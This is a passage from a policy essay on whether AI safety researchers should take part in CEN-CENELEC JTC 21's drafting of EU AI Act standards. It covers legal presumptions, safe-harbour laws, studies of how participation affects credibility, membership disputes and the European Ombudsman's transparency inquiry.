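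Outsiders may learn the verdict but little about the reasons for it. In a similar 2026 decision on six standards for digital product passports, the European Commission stated in a single recital that all six satisfied the relevant articles of the law. Readers cannot tell from that recital which clauses worried the reviewers or whether the reviewers compared the standards with stricter alternatives.

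The criteria the Commission has described concern a standard's text, and none suggests that a draft gets an easier review because a respected researcher worked on it. Participation may still matter slightly, because the Commission must also ensure that the standards bodies followed EU procedure, which includes encouraging societal groups to take part. The Commission might question a committee that had no members from such groups. But JTC 21 already has some, so one more safety researcher is unlikely to decide whether the Commission cites a standard. She could make more difference by getting a stricter requirement into the text, since the Commission may not notice if it is missing.

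### Standards in private lawsuits

The presumption binds the authorities that enforce the Act, but a company may also face lawsuits under other laws. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) concerned crushed stone that a builder had used under a youth centre in Dublin. The building cracked after pyrite in the stone swelled. EU law presumed that construction products made to the harmonised standard were fit for use. The EU's Court of Justice held that this presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone was of merchantable quality under the law on sales contracts.

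The case concerned an older directive on construction products, and its result doesn't automatically apply to AI. But it shows that protection under one law need not extend to another. A woman whom the hiring software ranked too low could still bring a discrimination claim against the employer, and EN 18286 would not create a presumption that the employer had treated her fairly.

American negligence law gives standards less weight than Article 40 does. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and thereby causes harm. The leading case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed weather forecasts that could have kept them in port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, so the owner could say that it had followed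 normal industry practice. Judge Learned Hand ruled against it anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a useful precaution, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required."

The rule today is similar. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely used summary of American case law, following an industry custom is evidence of reasonable care and departing from it is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. Courts generally treat voluntary standards similarly. Medical malpractice is an important exception, because courts have traditionally defined reasonable care by doctors' customary practice.

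Suppose a company tested an AI system exactly as ISO/IEC 42001 and its own procedures required, and the system injured someone. The company's lawyer would show the jury the standard. The injured person's lawyer could call an expert to testify that the standard was weak and that an inexpensive extra test would have found the fault. If the jury believed the expert, the company could lose.

Who wrote the standard could matter here, though it doesn't under Article 40. If only AI companies had drafted it, the injured person's lawyer could argue that it was self-serving. If independent safety researchers had helped, the company could answer that even its critics had accepted the text. That would be misleading if the researchers had argued against the text and lost, but a jury might not hear about their objections.

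### American laws that reward compliance

Several states have passed laws that give companies some of the protection they lack under negligence law. The idea came to AI from computer security. In 2018, Ohio passed a law that gives companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. These frameworks include the ISO 27000 family of security standards and one from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The defence makes it harder to win a lawsuit over a breach, even if a more careful company would have kept the data safe.

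Colorado's AI Act of 2024 applied the idea to high-risk AI. A company that broke the law had a defence against the state's attorney general if it met two conditions:

- It found and corrected the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review.
- It otherwise complied with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework that was at least as demanding.

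Colorado's 2024 text therefore rewarded companies for following the standard that the Commission rejected for Article 17. The two decisions aren't strictly contradictory, because Colorado also required the company to find and fix its mistake, while a European presumption applies before anyone has found a mistake. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start of the Act to June 2026, after companies pressed for changes.

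The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It bans a short list of uses, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and only the attorney general can enforce these bans. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, adversarial testing or following a state agency's guidelines. Discovering the violation through an internal review also counts, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. A company that followed NIST's guidance but did not discover its violation would therefore not qualify.

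It is hard to determine whether a company "substantially complies" with a framework like NIST's. The framework is voluntary guidance that companies can adapt to their circumstances, so it contains few firm requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 does contain requirements, and independent auditors can certify that a company meets them. A court could probably decide more easily whether a company had followed the ISO standard, though that wouldn't make the standard any stricter.

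California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state authorise private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over injury or property damage. An organisation with well-known safety researchers on its staff might have won the state's approval more easily. If its tests had then proved weak, the researchers' reputations would have indirectly helped developers defend themselves in court.

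A framework's reputation can also matter under the Colorado and Texas laws. Both name specific frameworks, and companies that follow these get the same benefit whoever wrote them. But both also accept other "recognized" frameworks. If a group of AI companies wrote a new one, they would have to show that people outside the group took it seriously, and having independent researchers' names on it could help.

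### Why judges may accept a company's procedures

Companies may also gain protection that no statute promises. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) investigated how American federal judges treated employers' internal procedures in discrimination cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers should comply. Employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, special offices and grievance procedures. Edelman and colleagues suspected that judges had gradually come to treat these as signs of compliance, whether or not they worked.

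Sociologists and legal scholars analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished between judges who merely mentioned a company's procedures, judges who treated them as relevant, and judges who deferred to them. A judge who deferred inferred from the existence of a policy or procedure that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it was any good.

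Judges deferred more often as the period went on. They were more likely to defer when the people suing had little power or few resources, and when the legal argument depended on something a judge could not observe directly, such as an employer's motives. Edelman and colleagues called the wider process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what the law means in practice.

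The parallel with AI is fairly close. The AI Act also leaves central terms undefined, companies are again building internal procedures to show that they comply, and few judges can look inside a model to see why it rejected an applicant. A judge might well accept a certificate or a thick file of test results instead. But the study relied on written opinions, which leave out the many disputes that the parties settle and can't show whether an employer really discriminated. It also covered personnel procedures in American companies, and did not test formal standards or the reputations of the people who write them.

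The employers' experience even gives a useful argument to people who think safety researchers should take part. The employers mostly designed their procedures with their own lawyers and personnel managers, and judges deferred to those procedures without needing a critic's endorsement. If courts can accept a procedure simply because most large companies have one, safety researchers who refuse to help with a weak AI standard may not prevent courts from accepting it.

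### Protection outside the courts

A company often wants to convince customers, insurers and investors as well as judges and regulators. An employer choosing between two hiring products may ask whether either follows a recognised standard, and an insurer or investor may ask the same. They aren't required to draw any conclusion from the answer, and they may not read the standard, so its reputation can matter more to them than to an official who checks compliance item by item.

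Buyers can misunderstand what a standard does. In July 2026, BSI, the British standards body, advertised its edition of EN 18286 as providing "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The Commission had not yet cited the standard, so following it gave no presumption. After the citation in October, the presumption covered only Article 17. A buyer who read the advertisement could easily have thought that a hiring product made under EN 18286 met the whole Act, including the rules on bias and accuracy.

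The announcement on the CEN-CENELEC website also appealed to consumers. It said that the standard meant "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" and that experts from ANEC, a consumer group, had argued for clear requirements and accountability. Both statements may be true, but the announcement doesn't tell readers which of the consumer advocates' proposals failed. A company can repeat it to customers no matter which proposals those were.

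## Does the presence of independent experts make a standard more credible?

People who object to safety researchers joining a committee assume that the researchers' presence will make someone outside it trust the standard more. That might be lawmakers deciding whether to leave the details of a law to a standard, a regulator deciding whether to cite the standard, judges, buyers or the general public. These groups differ greatly in how much they know about the committee's work. A Commission official may have sat through the meeting in which a researcher lost an argument, while most buyers have never heard of JTC 21.

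Social scientists have mostly tested how the public and consumers respond to expert involvement, since these groups are easy to recruit for surveys. The best evidence on lawmakers and regulators comes from individual cases. Almost none of the research concerns safety researchers, so we have to infer the effect of their participation from the effects of civil-society groups, women legislators, auditors and industrial hygienists.

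### Experiments on the public

Bernauer and Gampfer (2013), in *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, randomly assigned survey respondents to read different descriptions of how governments make international climate policy. Only some of the descriptions included civil-society organisations in the process. Respondents thought the process more legitimate when these organisations took part. Because assignment was random, the result is unlikely to reflect differences between the groups of respondents.

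This result fits the objection to joining, but it also has a more innocent explanation. People who hear that environmental groups helped make a policy may conclude that the policy is better, and they may well be right. The objection requires that people accept a bad decision more readily because of who helped make it.

Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2019) tested a similar question in *All Male Panels?*. They showed Americans a news story about a legislative committee, either all men or half women, that strengthened or weakened rules against sexual harassment. When the committee weakened the rules, readers accepted the decision more readily if half of the members were women. This effect was strongest among men, who tended to have less certain views about women's rights. Readers also saw the procedure as more legitimate when half of the members were women, whichever way the committee decided.

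If safety researchers have the same effect, their presence would especially help a weak standard. People without firm views might also be the easiest to sway, and few people have firm views on how a company should document its training data. But readers of the news story learned who was on the committee and what it had decided, and anyone could see that a weaker penalty for harassment was bad for women. People who buy hiring software usually don't know who wrote the standard or whether it is weak, so the researchers' presence might have no effect on them unless the seller mentions it in its brochure.

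### Experiments and surveys on buyers

Darnall, Ji and Vázquez-Brust (2018) studied a related question about ecolabels, which mark products as better for the environment. In *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship, and Consumers' Ecolabel Use*, they surveyed more than 1,200 consumers about whom they trusted for environmental information and which labels they used. People who trusted governments or environmental groups used labels sponsored by them more, whether or not an outside auditor had certified the labels. People who distrusted business tended to avoid labels sponsored by business associations, but certification by an outside auditor seemed to offset some of this distrust.

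This survey had no random assignment, so it can't prove that the sponsor's identity caused anyone to use a label. But it makes sense that an outsider's name would add the most credibility where buyers would otherwise suspect companies of assessing themselves too leniently. If the same is true of AI, safety researchers add little credibility to a standard that a trusted public body has already approved, and more to one that industry wrote for itself.

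For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census, about labels on AI systems. A certification label increased participants' trust in a system and their willingness to use it, and it did so more when the stakes were high than when they were low. In the interviews, people thought a label could ease their worries about privacy but would do less for worries about how well the system worked.

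The study is good evidence that members of the public respond to a label. It doesn't test whether they respond to who wrote the standard behind it, and a company could display the same label even if no safety researcher had helped write the standard. The participants were members of the public, whereas the buyer of a high-risk system is often a hospital, a bank or an employer with a legal department.

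Researchers' names can probably lend a standard some credibility. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) found that about half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, and Facebook ranked lowest. The survey predates ChatGPT, and public opinion of AI researchers may have changed since then.

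### How much trust does attendance deserve?

Most of these studies treat extra trust as a good thing or only measure it. The objection to joining concerns trust that a standard doesn't deserve, which is harder to measure because one has to know how much trust the standard deserves. A small calculation with invented numbers helps here.

Suppose that half of all standards are strong and half are weak, and that safety researchers sit on 90% of the committees that produce strong standards and 80% of those that produce weak ones. Someone who learns that researchers helped produce a standard should then raise her estimate that it is strong from 50% to only 53%, because researchers sit on most committees of both kinds. If researchers instead walked out of committees that were heading for a weak standard, and so remained on only 30% of them, the estimate should rise to 75%.

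| Researchers remain on | Strong standards | Weak standards | Chance the standard is strong if researchers took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all committees | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Mostly committees with good texts | 90% | 30% | 75% |

Buyers will trust a standard far too much if they assume that researchers would have left a bad committee, when in fact researchers stay on almost all bad committees. This is roughly what opponents of joining fear. To correct the mistake, outsiders would need to know who took part, who left and who objected. At JTC 21 they can't easily find this out, because the confidentiality rules stop members from naming one another.

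Officials at the Commission know more and read the text, so they are less likely to assume that the experts who attended approve of it. But officials are sometimes short of time or expertise too, and a well-known American case suggests what can happen when they are.

### Limits on chemicals at work

The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists is a private association, despite its official-sounding name. Its members traditionally worked for government agencies and universities. Since the 1940s, one of its committees has published limits on chemicals in workplace air, which it later named threshold limit values. The committee believes that nearly all workers can breathe air at these concentrations day after day without harm. Hygienists treated the list as the work of neutral experts.

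In *Corporate influence on threshold limit values*, Castleman and Ziem (1988) examined how the committee had set its limits. Unpublished communications from companies had played an important part for 104 substances, and the committee's documentation relied on nothing else for 15 of these. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies of the communications but mostly failed to get them. They also found that the committee had given Dow and DuPont employees, listed as consultants, the main responsibility for limits on chemicals their own companies made.

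An unpublished source doesn't prove that a limit is too high. Companies often held the only measurements of what their workers breathed, and a committee that refused to use them might have had to guess. Better evidence comes from *But they are not thresholds*, in which Roach and Rappaport (1990) went back to the studies of human exposure that the committee had cited in 1976. Where workers had been exposed at or below the limit, only 11 cases showed no ill effects, and in 8 cases everyone exposed had suffered some. The limits matched the measured exposures much better than they matched the frequency of harm. Roach and Rappaport concluded that the committee had set many of its limits at levels that industry could already achieve.

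The association usually answers such criticism by saying that it never meant the values to be law. It describes them as guidelines for trained hygienists, who should not treat them as a sharp line between safe and dangerous air. That is a fair defence of the committee's intentions, but the committee had little control over how others used its list. In 1971 the new US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted about 400 limits from the 1968 edition as binding rules, which turned guidance for hygienists into something employers could comply with.

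OSHA probably didn't adopt the list only because of the experts' reputation. Congress had told the agency to adopt existing federal and consensus standards in its first two years, without the usual hearings, and the government had already imposed the 1968 list on its contractors. A new agency with hundreds of chemicals to regulate and no limits of its own would have been tempted by any complete list. Still, it is hard to imagine OSHA adopting a list that Dow and DuPont had published under their own names. We can't tell from this case how much the list's reputation mattered and how much its convenience did. An AI Act standard with respected experts behind it would have both advantages if it arrived when the Commission was in a hurry.

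The later history suggests that a weak standard is hard to fix after it is adopted. The association later tightened many of its values, but OSHA's rules did not change automatically. In 1989, OSHA tried to lower about 200 limits and add more than 160 new ones in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw the rule out in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply, though OSHA now considers many of them outdated. When Castleman and Ziem damaged the list's reputation, the limits OSHA had taken from it were already law and did not depend on that reputation.

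The hygienists ran the committee and published the limits under their association's name, so they could have refused figures they were unable to check. A safety researcher in JTC 21 is one of more than a hundred experts and has no such power. She is less to blame for the result, but her participation also lends the standard less credibility.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

The argument about independent experts in European AI standards has been partly an argument about numbers. CEN and CENELEC publish no list of JTC 21's members, and its secretariat did not answer when the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates business lobbying in Brussels, asked for one. The group therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles or whom colleagues described as members, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources. The result,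 in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, was a list of 143 people:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together make up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM. All four members from Chinese companies worked for Huawei.

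In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a functional feature of highly technical standards. It put the membership at more than 200 and had no official breakdown. Thirteen months later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission still had no official statistics, but it now cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission did not give the percentage or the number of respondents, and the results are on a platform that the public cannot access.

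Both counts could have been made in good faith. In Corporate Europe Observatory's list, 65 people, or 45%, worked for neither a corporation nor a consultancy. If all of them belonged to one of the Commission's four groups, and at least seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, those groups would make up a majority of the same list. A freelance consultant might well describe themselves that way. But insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Consultants don't have to reveal their clients, so one who is counted as independent could be representing a large company.

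The two methods also reach different people. Consultants and corporate staff have a commercial reason to advertise their standards work on LinkedIn, which would make industry's share look larger than it is. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias, and several insiders thought its list looked accurate, though the group could not confirm every name. A questionnaire about inclusiveness may attract more replies from people who care about it. The membership may also have changed between the two counts. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members and the 143 names were right, 36 of the 57 missing people would have to come from outside industry and consulting for such members to be a majority. That is possible, but the missing people would then be quite different from those on the list.

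A majority would not mean much if its members rarely spoke. An officer of one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five did the writing. Another expert saw people from seven countries raise their hands and make very similar points, then realised that they all had the same line manager. Both accounts are anonymous and may not be typical. But a headcount would not reveal this kind of coordination between colleagues, and a count of employers would reveal it only if somebody published who employs each member.

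Better figures exist for some of the national committees that decide how their countries vote. Using membership lists published by the national bodies, Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the AI committees in France, Britain and the Netherlands. In France, 4% of members came from civil society and 18% were academics or researchers. In Britain, only two of the 89 members came from civil society, although one in five was an academic. Even if independent experts are a majority in JTC 21's working groups, they seem to be a minority on these national committees.

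### Presence as a defence

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the European Commission whether it was risky to let private parties write harmonised standards for the AI Act, the first law for which such standards would deal explicitly with fundamental rights. In its letter of January 2025, the Commission replied that experts in fundamental rights were taking part, far more than for other product laws. It named ANEC, ETUC, Equinet, the children's rights group 5Rights and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that examines algorithms for bias. It added that its own officials were following the work more closely than usual.

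In the letter, the Commission used these groups' presence to defend the process, not any particular clause. It did not claim that the groups approved of the drafts, and for the texts themselves it relied on its own later assessment and on member states' right to object. But the question had been about the risk of a bad outcome, so a reader could easily take the list of names as a reason to expect a good one.

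CEN and CENELEC did something similar in October 2025. Their governing boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see these drafts for information and final comments. This reduced the influence of everyone outside the small group. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described the decision as "taken in consultation with" institutional partners and the recognised stakeholder organisations. Those consulted may still have objected strongly, and a reader can't tell from this phrase whether any did.

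The European Commission's letter of February 2026 is the clearest sign that participation affects a regulator's choices. The Ombudsman had asked whether the Commission would write its own common specifications if the standards were deficient. The Commission replied that it valued standards because they reflect the state of the art and "the consensus by industry and societal players". It would therefore stay committed to JTC 21 and had no plans for common specifications at that stage. It said it would reconsider if a finished standard failed its assessment.

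This matters more than praise for inclusiveness would, because common specifications are one of the alternatives companies would face without the standard. If societal groups had boycotted JTC 21, the Commission could not have given this reason. But it would probably have found others and might have made the same decision, since writing technical rules for every kind of high-risk AI is a lot of work and the Commission was already worried about delays.

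The critics supplied some of the evidence. ETUC, the trade unions' own organisation, chairs the task group that ran the March questionnaire, according to its *STAND Newsletter May 2025* (2025). The group wanted to assess how well different interests were represented and find ways to improve this. The Commission then cited the result to answer a complaint that industry dominated the committee. Yet Natalia Giorgi of ETUC had told Corporate Europe Observatory that "you can't give [decisions about] fundamental rights to private organisations." The Commission could use ETUC's participation and its efforts to improve the process without mentioning that ETUC had publicly doubted the basis of that process.

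But participation also hurt the committee's reputation. Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed more than ten people active in AI standards and relied on them for its account of identical comments from different countries. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, explained how a large company could send its best people to the German and French committees, repeat the same position in other countries, and so settle a question before the European meeting. Someone who had boycotted standards work would have found that hard to describe. The effect on the committee's credibility depends on whether the public hears more from insiders who criticise it or from officials who list the insiders' employers.

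### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which treat harmonised standards as part of EU law and require the Commission to monitor their development in detail. She asked for the number of members representing each kind of interest and for a list of names and affiliations that her staff could inspect.

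Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the European Commission to hold standards bodies to the rules for its own expert groups. The bodies would then have to publish their members' affiliations and their minutes, and consultants would have to disclose their clients. The Commission objected that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, a rule that would force every company that sells AI to leave JTC 21. This is a good argument against applying the conflict rule, but a weak one against publishing affiliations, since a company can disclose a conflict and keep its seat. The Commission also argued that releasing minutes and other preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which make money by selling standards.

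On 30 April 2026, Anjinho wrote again in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She accepted that the Commission had clarified several matters, including its efforts to make the process inclusive, but thought important issues remained, "particularly concerning the transparency" of the process. She wanted her staff to ask whether the Commission had any legal means of forcing the standards bodies to be more open, and how it would handle requests for their documents.

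The complaint concerned both balance and secrecy, but by April the Ombudsman was focusing mainly on secrecy. On balance, the evidence of participation may have helped the Commission, which could point to named groups, grants and a task group on inclusiveness. But Anjinho did not declare the committee balanced, and she had good reason to put transparency first, because outsiders cannot determine whether industry dominates JTC 21 while its members' employers are secret.

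On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to ensure that the organisations developing the AI standards become more transparent about that work. The Ombudsman can criticise and recommend but can't compel, so any change depends on the Commission and the standards bodies. The Commission's October 2026 proposal on standards bodies would also add transparency and accountability requirements, according to The Brussels Times.

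Publishing affiliations would help with both worries in this dispute, because outsiders could check whether seven similar comments came from one company and whether the independent experts whom officials mention actually attend. It would not tell them what those experts thought of the text. For that they would need the minutes or a record of objections, which the Commission had declined to release. The Commission had also cited EN 18286 more than six weeks before the Ombudsman's announcement, so companies could already rely on the standard while the public had no way to look up who employed the people who wrote it.

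## What do independent experts change, and what happens without them?

The published text of EN 18286 doesn't show which requirements an independent expert fought for or which ones the committee cut. The case for joining a standards committee depends on how much better the text becomes, and the best evidence on that comes from interviews with trade unionists, consumer advocates, academics and company staff who write standards. Hardly any of that evidence concerns people who work on AI safety.

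### How a requirement gets weaker

A committee can empty a requirement without deleting it. Suppose the hiring software from the earlier example wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 18% of qualified women, so that women suffer this error 1.8 times as often. Here are four versions of a clause about the problem, all of them invented:

| Version | Wording | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
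| Fixed limit | The provider shall not sell the system if it wrongly rejects qualified applicants of one sex more than 1.25 times as often as those of the other. | Fix the software, because 1.8 is over the limit |
| Company's own limit | The provider shall set a maximum ratio and shall not sell the system if it exceeds that ratio. | Set the maximum at 2 and sell the software |
| Duty to document | The provider shall consider differences in error rates between the sexes and document its conclusions. | Write a memo and sell the software |
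| Recommendation | The provider should consider differences in error rates between the sexes. | Nothing |

There is a reasonable argument for each change. The right limit may differ between a hospital and a warehouse, so perhaps the company should choose it. A company with few applicants can't calculate a reliable ratio, so perhaps it should only have to consider the matter. A small firm may lack the staff to do even that. A researcher who resists every change can look inflexible, even though the changes together let the company sell the same software as before.

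ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, lets a company set its own limits. An expert quoted in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, explained that the standard sets no thresholds. The company defines its performance requirements, documents them and demonstrates that it has met them, and an auditor then checks the company against its own target. The expert thought this necessary because detailed thresholds could soon be out of date, and management standards of this kind are popular with companies worldwide. Other experts told Gornet that the standard left so much to the company that certification was pointless.

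Definitions can have a similar effect. ISO/IEC 22989, which sets out the vocabulary of AI, defines "performance" as a "measurable result". An academic complained to Gornet that an ISO text on data quality defined representativeness by the number of representative elements in a dataset, which is circular. If a standard required "representative" data under that definition, a hiring company wouldn't know whether its data included enough women.

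A European committee can also end up with a weak standard by adopting an existing one. Under an agreement between ISO and CEN, each body can adopt the other's standards. Some experts told Gornet that people active at ISO discourage JTC 21 from starting work on subjects ISO already covers. Reusing ISO's work saves effort, and companies would rather comply with one standard than two. But ISO didn't write its standards to fit the AI Act. In its *STAND Newsletter* (2024), ETUC warned that a proposed AI project in ISO/TC 260, the committee on human resource management, could set lower requirements than the European work and that Europe might later adopt the result.

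Opponents of a requirement can also wear out its supporters. One expert told Gornet that someone who wants no standard at all can spend three hours on a single paragraph, because nobody has the right to stop him. Another said the proposal for JTC 21's main standard on trustworthiness took two years and was two paragraphs long. Some computer scientists get bored and leave, and the people who remain decide what happens to the clauses those scientists wrote.

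### Does vague wording mean that companies got their way?

Sometimes nobody knows what the more precise wording should be. Standards take years to write, and AI changes a great deal in that time. One expert told Gornet they wondered whether JTC 21's standards would be obsolete before publication. Another contrasted AI with medical devices, where standards work well because the state of the art has been stable for years. A numerical threshold set too early could do harm if good systems fail to meet it or if it's based on the wrong measure, such as a "safety" benchmark that mostly measures a model's general ability.

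Other gaps are political. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) reports an example from James Davenport, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who represented Britain's standards body in JTC 21. No British or EU law specifies whether hiring software should put equal numbers of men and women on a shortlist or match the proportions among the applicants, but a program has to be given a rule. David Filip, who works on standards for Huawei, made a similar point about safety at work. A committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers a machine kills, but he didn't think it could decide how much surveillance of workers is acceptable to prevent an injury.

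Ansgar Koene of the consulting firm EY, who convened one of JTC 21's working groups, said that the experts "dance around" phrases in the AI Act such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to set society's norms. They preferred to specify procedures and documents so that public authorities could check a system against thresholds those authorities had set, but the authorities may not have set any.

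Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that a standard can never certify that a system respects fundamental rights, because whether it violates a right depends on context and is for a court to decide. They still think standards can encourage good practice. Their objection to certification is a strong argument against a European standard that declares a certain amount of discrimination acceptable. It applies less well to accuracy or security, where engineers can often measure what they care about.

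A preference for procedures doesn't show whose interests an expert represents. In Gornet's interviews, some company experts wanted firms to set their own thresholds, and some civil-society experts also opposed thresholds because they thought transparency protected fundamental rights better. Both positions lead to texts under which companies make their own decisions and document them. Those who wanted as much technical detail as possible were mostly academic computer scientists.

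One way to tell honest uncertainty from resistance is to propose requirements that don't need a threshold. A standard can require a company to measure its error rates by a specified method and show customers the results, even if nobody knows what error rate is acceptable. It can also require independent testers, or set a date by which the committee must reconsider the clause. If a company says the science is too immature to set a threshold but also opposes all of these requirements, immature science probably isn't its main reason.

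### What people inside the committees say

Gornet's thesis contains the most detailed study of JTC 21 from the inside. She and Hélène Herman interviewed 16 of its members for between half an hour and three hours each, joined the French standards body, AFNOR, and attended meetings of the working group on trustworthiness. They first published the study separately as *A peek into European standards making for AI* (Gornet and Herman, 2024). Six interviewees were computer scientists, five specialised in standards procedure, and five came from fields such as law or represented groups such as consumers and workers. Ten of the 16 had joined through AFNOR, so the study leans towards France. It doesn't report on safety researchers as a separate group, and Gornet last updated it in March 2025, before the first drafts went out for public enquiry.

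The interviews suggest that a determined newcomer could have more influence than the size of the committee implies. The working group on trustworthiness had 218 registered experts, but one interviewee estimated that only about fifteen people were active across all the working groups. The rest mostly read the documents and reported to their employers. If this estimate is roughly right, a safety researcher who writes text would be one of very few. JTC 21 was so short of people that newcomers sometimes quickly became editors, who compile the comments and direct the drafting. The head of a small company, who spent about 300 hours a year on one working group, said that the balance of power with the big firms changed once the company had mastered its subject and others saw that it was in charge.

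Other interviewees described large companies defeating proposals from outsiders. One told of seven objectors who all had the same manager, a story Corporate Europe Observatory also published. The two accounts may well come from the same person, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. But Gornet reports that several of her interviewees had witnessed similar behaviour.

In the thesis's one fairly concrete example of a victory over industry, companies at first opposed the trustworthiness standard, and it went ahead because the European Commission supported it, according to one expert. The Commission also dealt with the dispute over the meaning of "risk". ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the draft amendment to the Commission's request used the Act's definition. A committee that chose another definition would have risked rejection at the end. Hennessy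 and Mügge (2026), in *European standardization in flux*, write that the EU has, by its own admission, interfered in AI standards to an exceptional degree and taken an active part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights.

A safety researcher might therefore achieve more by convincing one Commission official than by convincing ten company delegates. She could also try this from outside the committee, but it would be harder without access to the drafts.

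The Ada Lovelace Institute held its seven interviews in spring 2022, when JTC 21 had barely begun and the Commission had not finalised its request. Most of the interviewees were based in Britain or Brussels, and the lead author herself took part in ETUC's AI task force. Its advantage over Gornet's study is that the interviewees gave their names, and some described particular changes:

| Who took part | What they say changed | Does anyone else confirm it? |
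|---|---|---|
| Philippe Saint-Aubin, for ETUC | One footnote in a 60-page standard | No |
| Chiara Giovannini, for ANEC | One line of a standard, after six years of contributions | No |
| Saint-Aubin, in an ISO working group on trustworthy AI | The group's roadmap, and more attention to decent work | Yes, Filip of Huawei, who led the group |
| People without computer science backgrounds, in a group on algorithmic bias at the engineers' association IEEE | Annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different countries | Yes, Koene of EY, who chaired the group |

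ANEC's extensive work produced only a footnote and a line. Filip said that even industry experts are lucky if one to three lines of their own text survive the editing, so by that measure ANEC did about as well as a typical company expert. How much a line matters depends on what it contains. A single "shall" can require every company that follows the standard to run a test, but the standards bodies' drafting rules don't allow ordinary footnotes to contain requirements.

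The changes that Filip and Koene confirmed are more convincing because neither man had an obvious reason to exaggerate the influence of a union or a social scientist, except perhaps to make his own group look inclusive. But those changes concern the agenda and the annexes, and neither man described an outsider winning a stricter requirement over a company's objections.

Giovannini described two such disputes that consumers lost. ANEC had evidence from burns hospitals that the permitted surface temperatures of household appliances were unsafe, but industry representatives wrote existing practice into the international standard anyway. She thought they wanted to avoid the cost of thicker or different materials. In a European committee on lifts, where most of the drafters came from five large manufacturers, the standard set the colour contrast of the buttons too low for people with poor sight.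 The European Commission then refused to cite that standard because it didn't meet the accessibility requirements. That refusal protected consumers better than anything ANEC had changed in the committee.

Adam Leon Smith, who also represented Britain's standards body, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that civil-society experts were helpful when they knew the subject. He would want an expert on homelessness for a standard on banking, but not necessarily an expert on voting rights. Many safety researchers could easily qualify, since they know how to evaluate models. They might do better than the consumer and union experts did, but we can't tell from these interviews.

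### What can ETUC, ANEC and safety groups show for their work?

ETUC and ANEC have described their work on the AI Act's standards in some detail. In June 2025, JTC 21 held internal ballots on the draft standards for risk management and quality management. ETUC's task force met on 13 June, reviewed both drafts and sent the working group a joint set of comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. ETUC did not say which clauses it wanted to change or, later, which of its comments were accepted.

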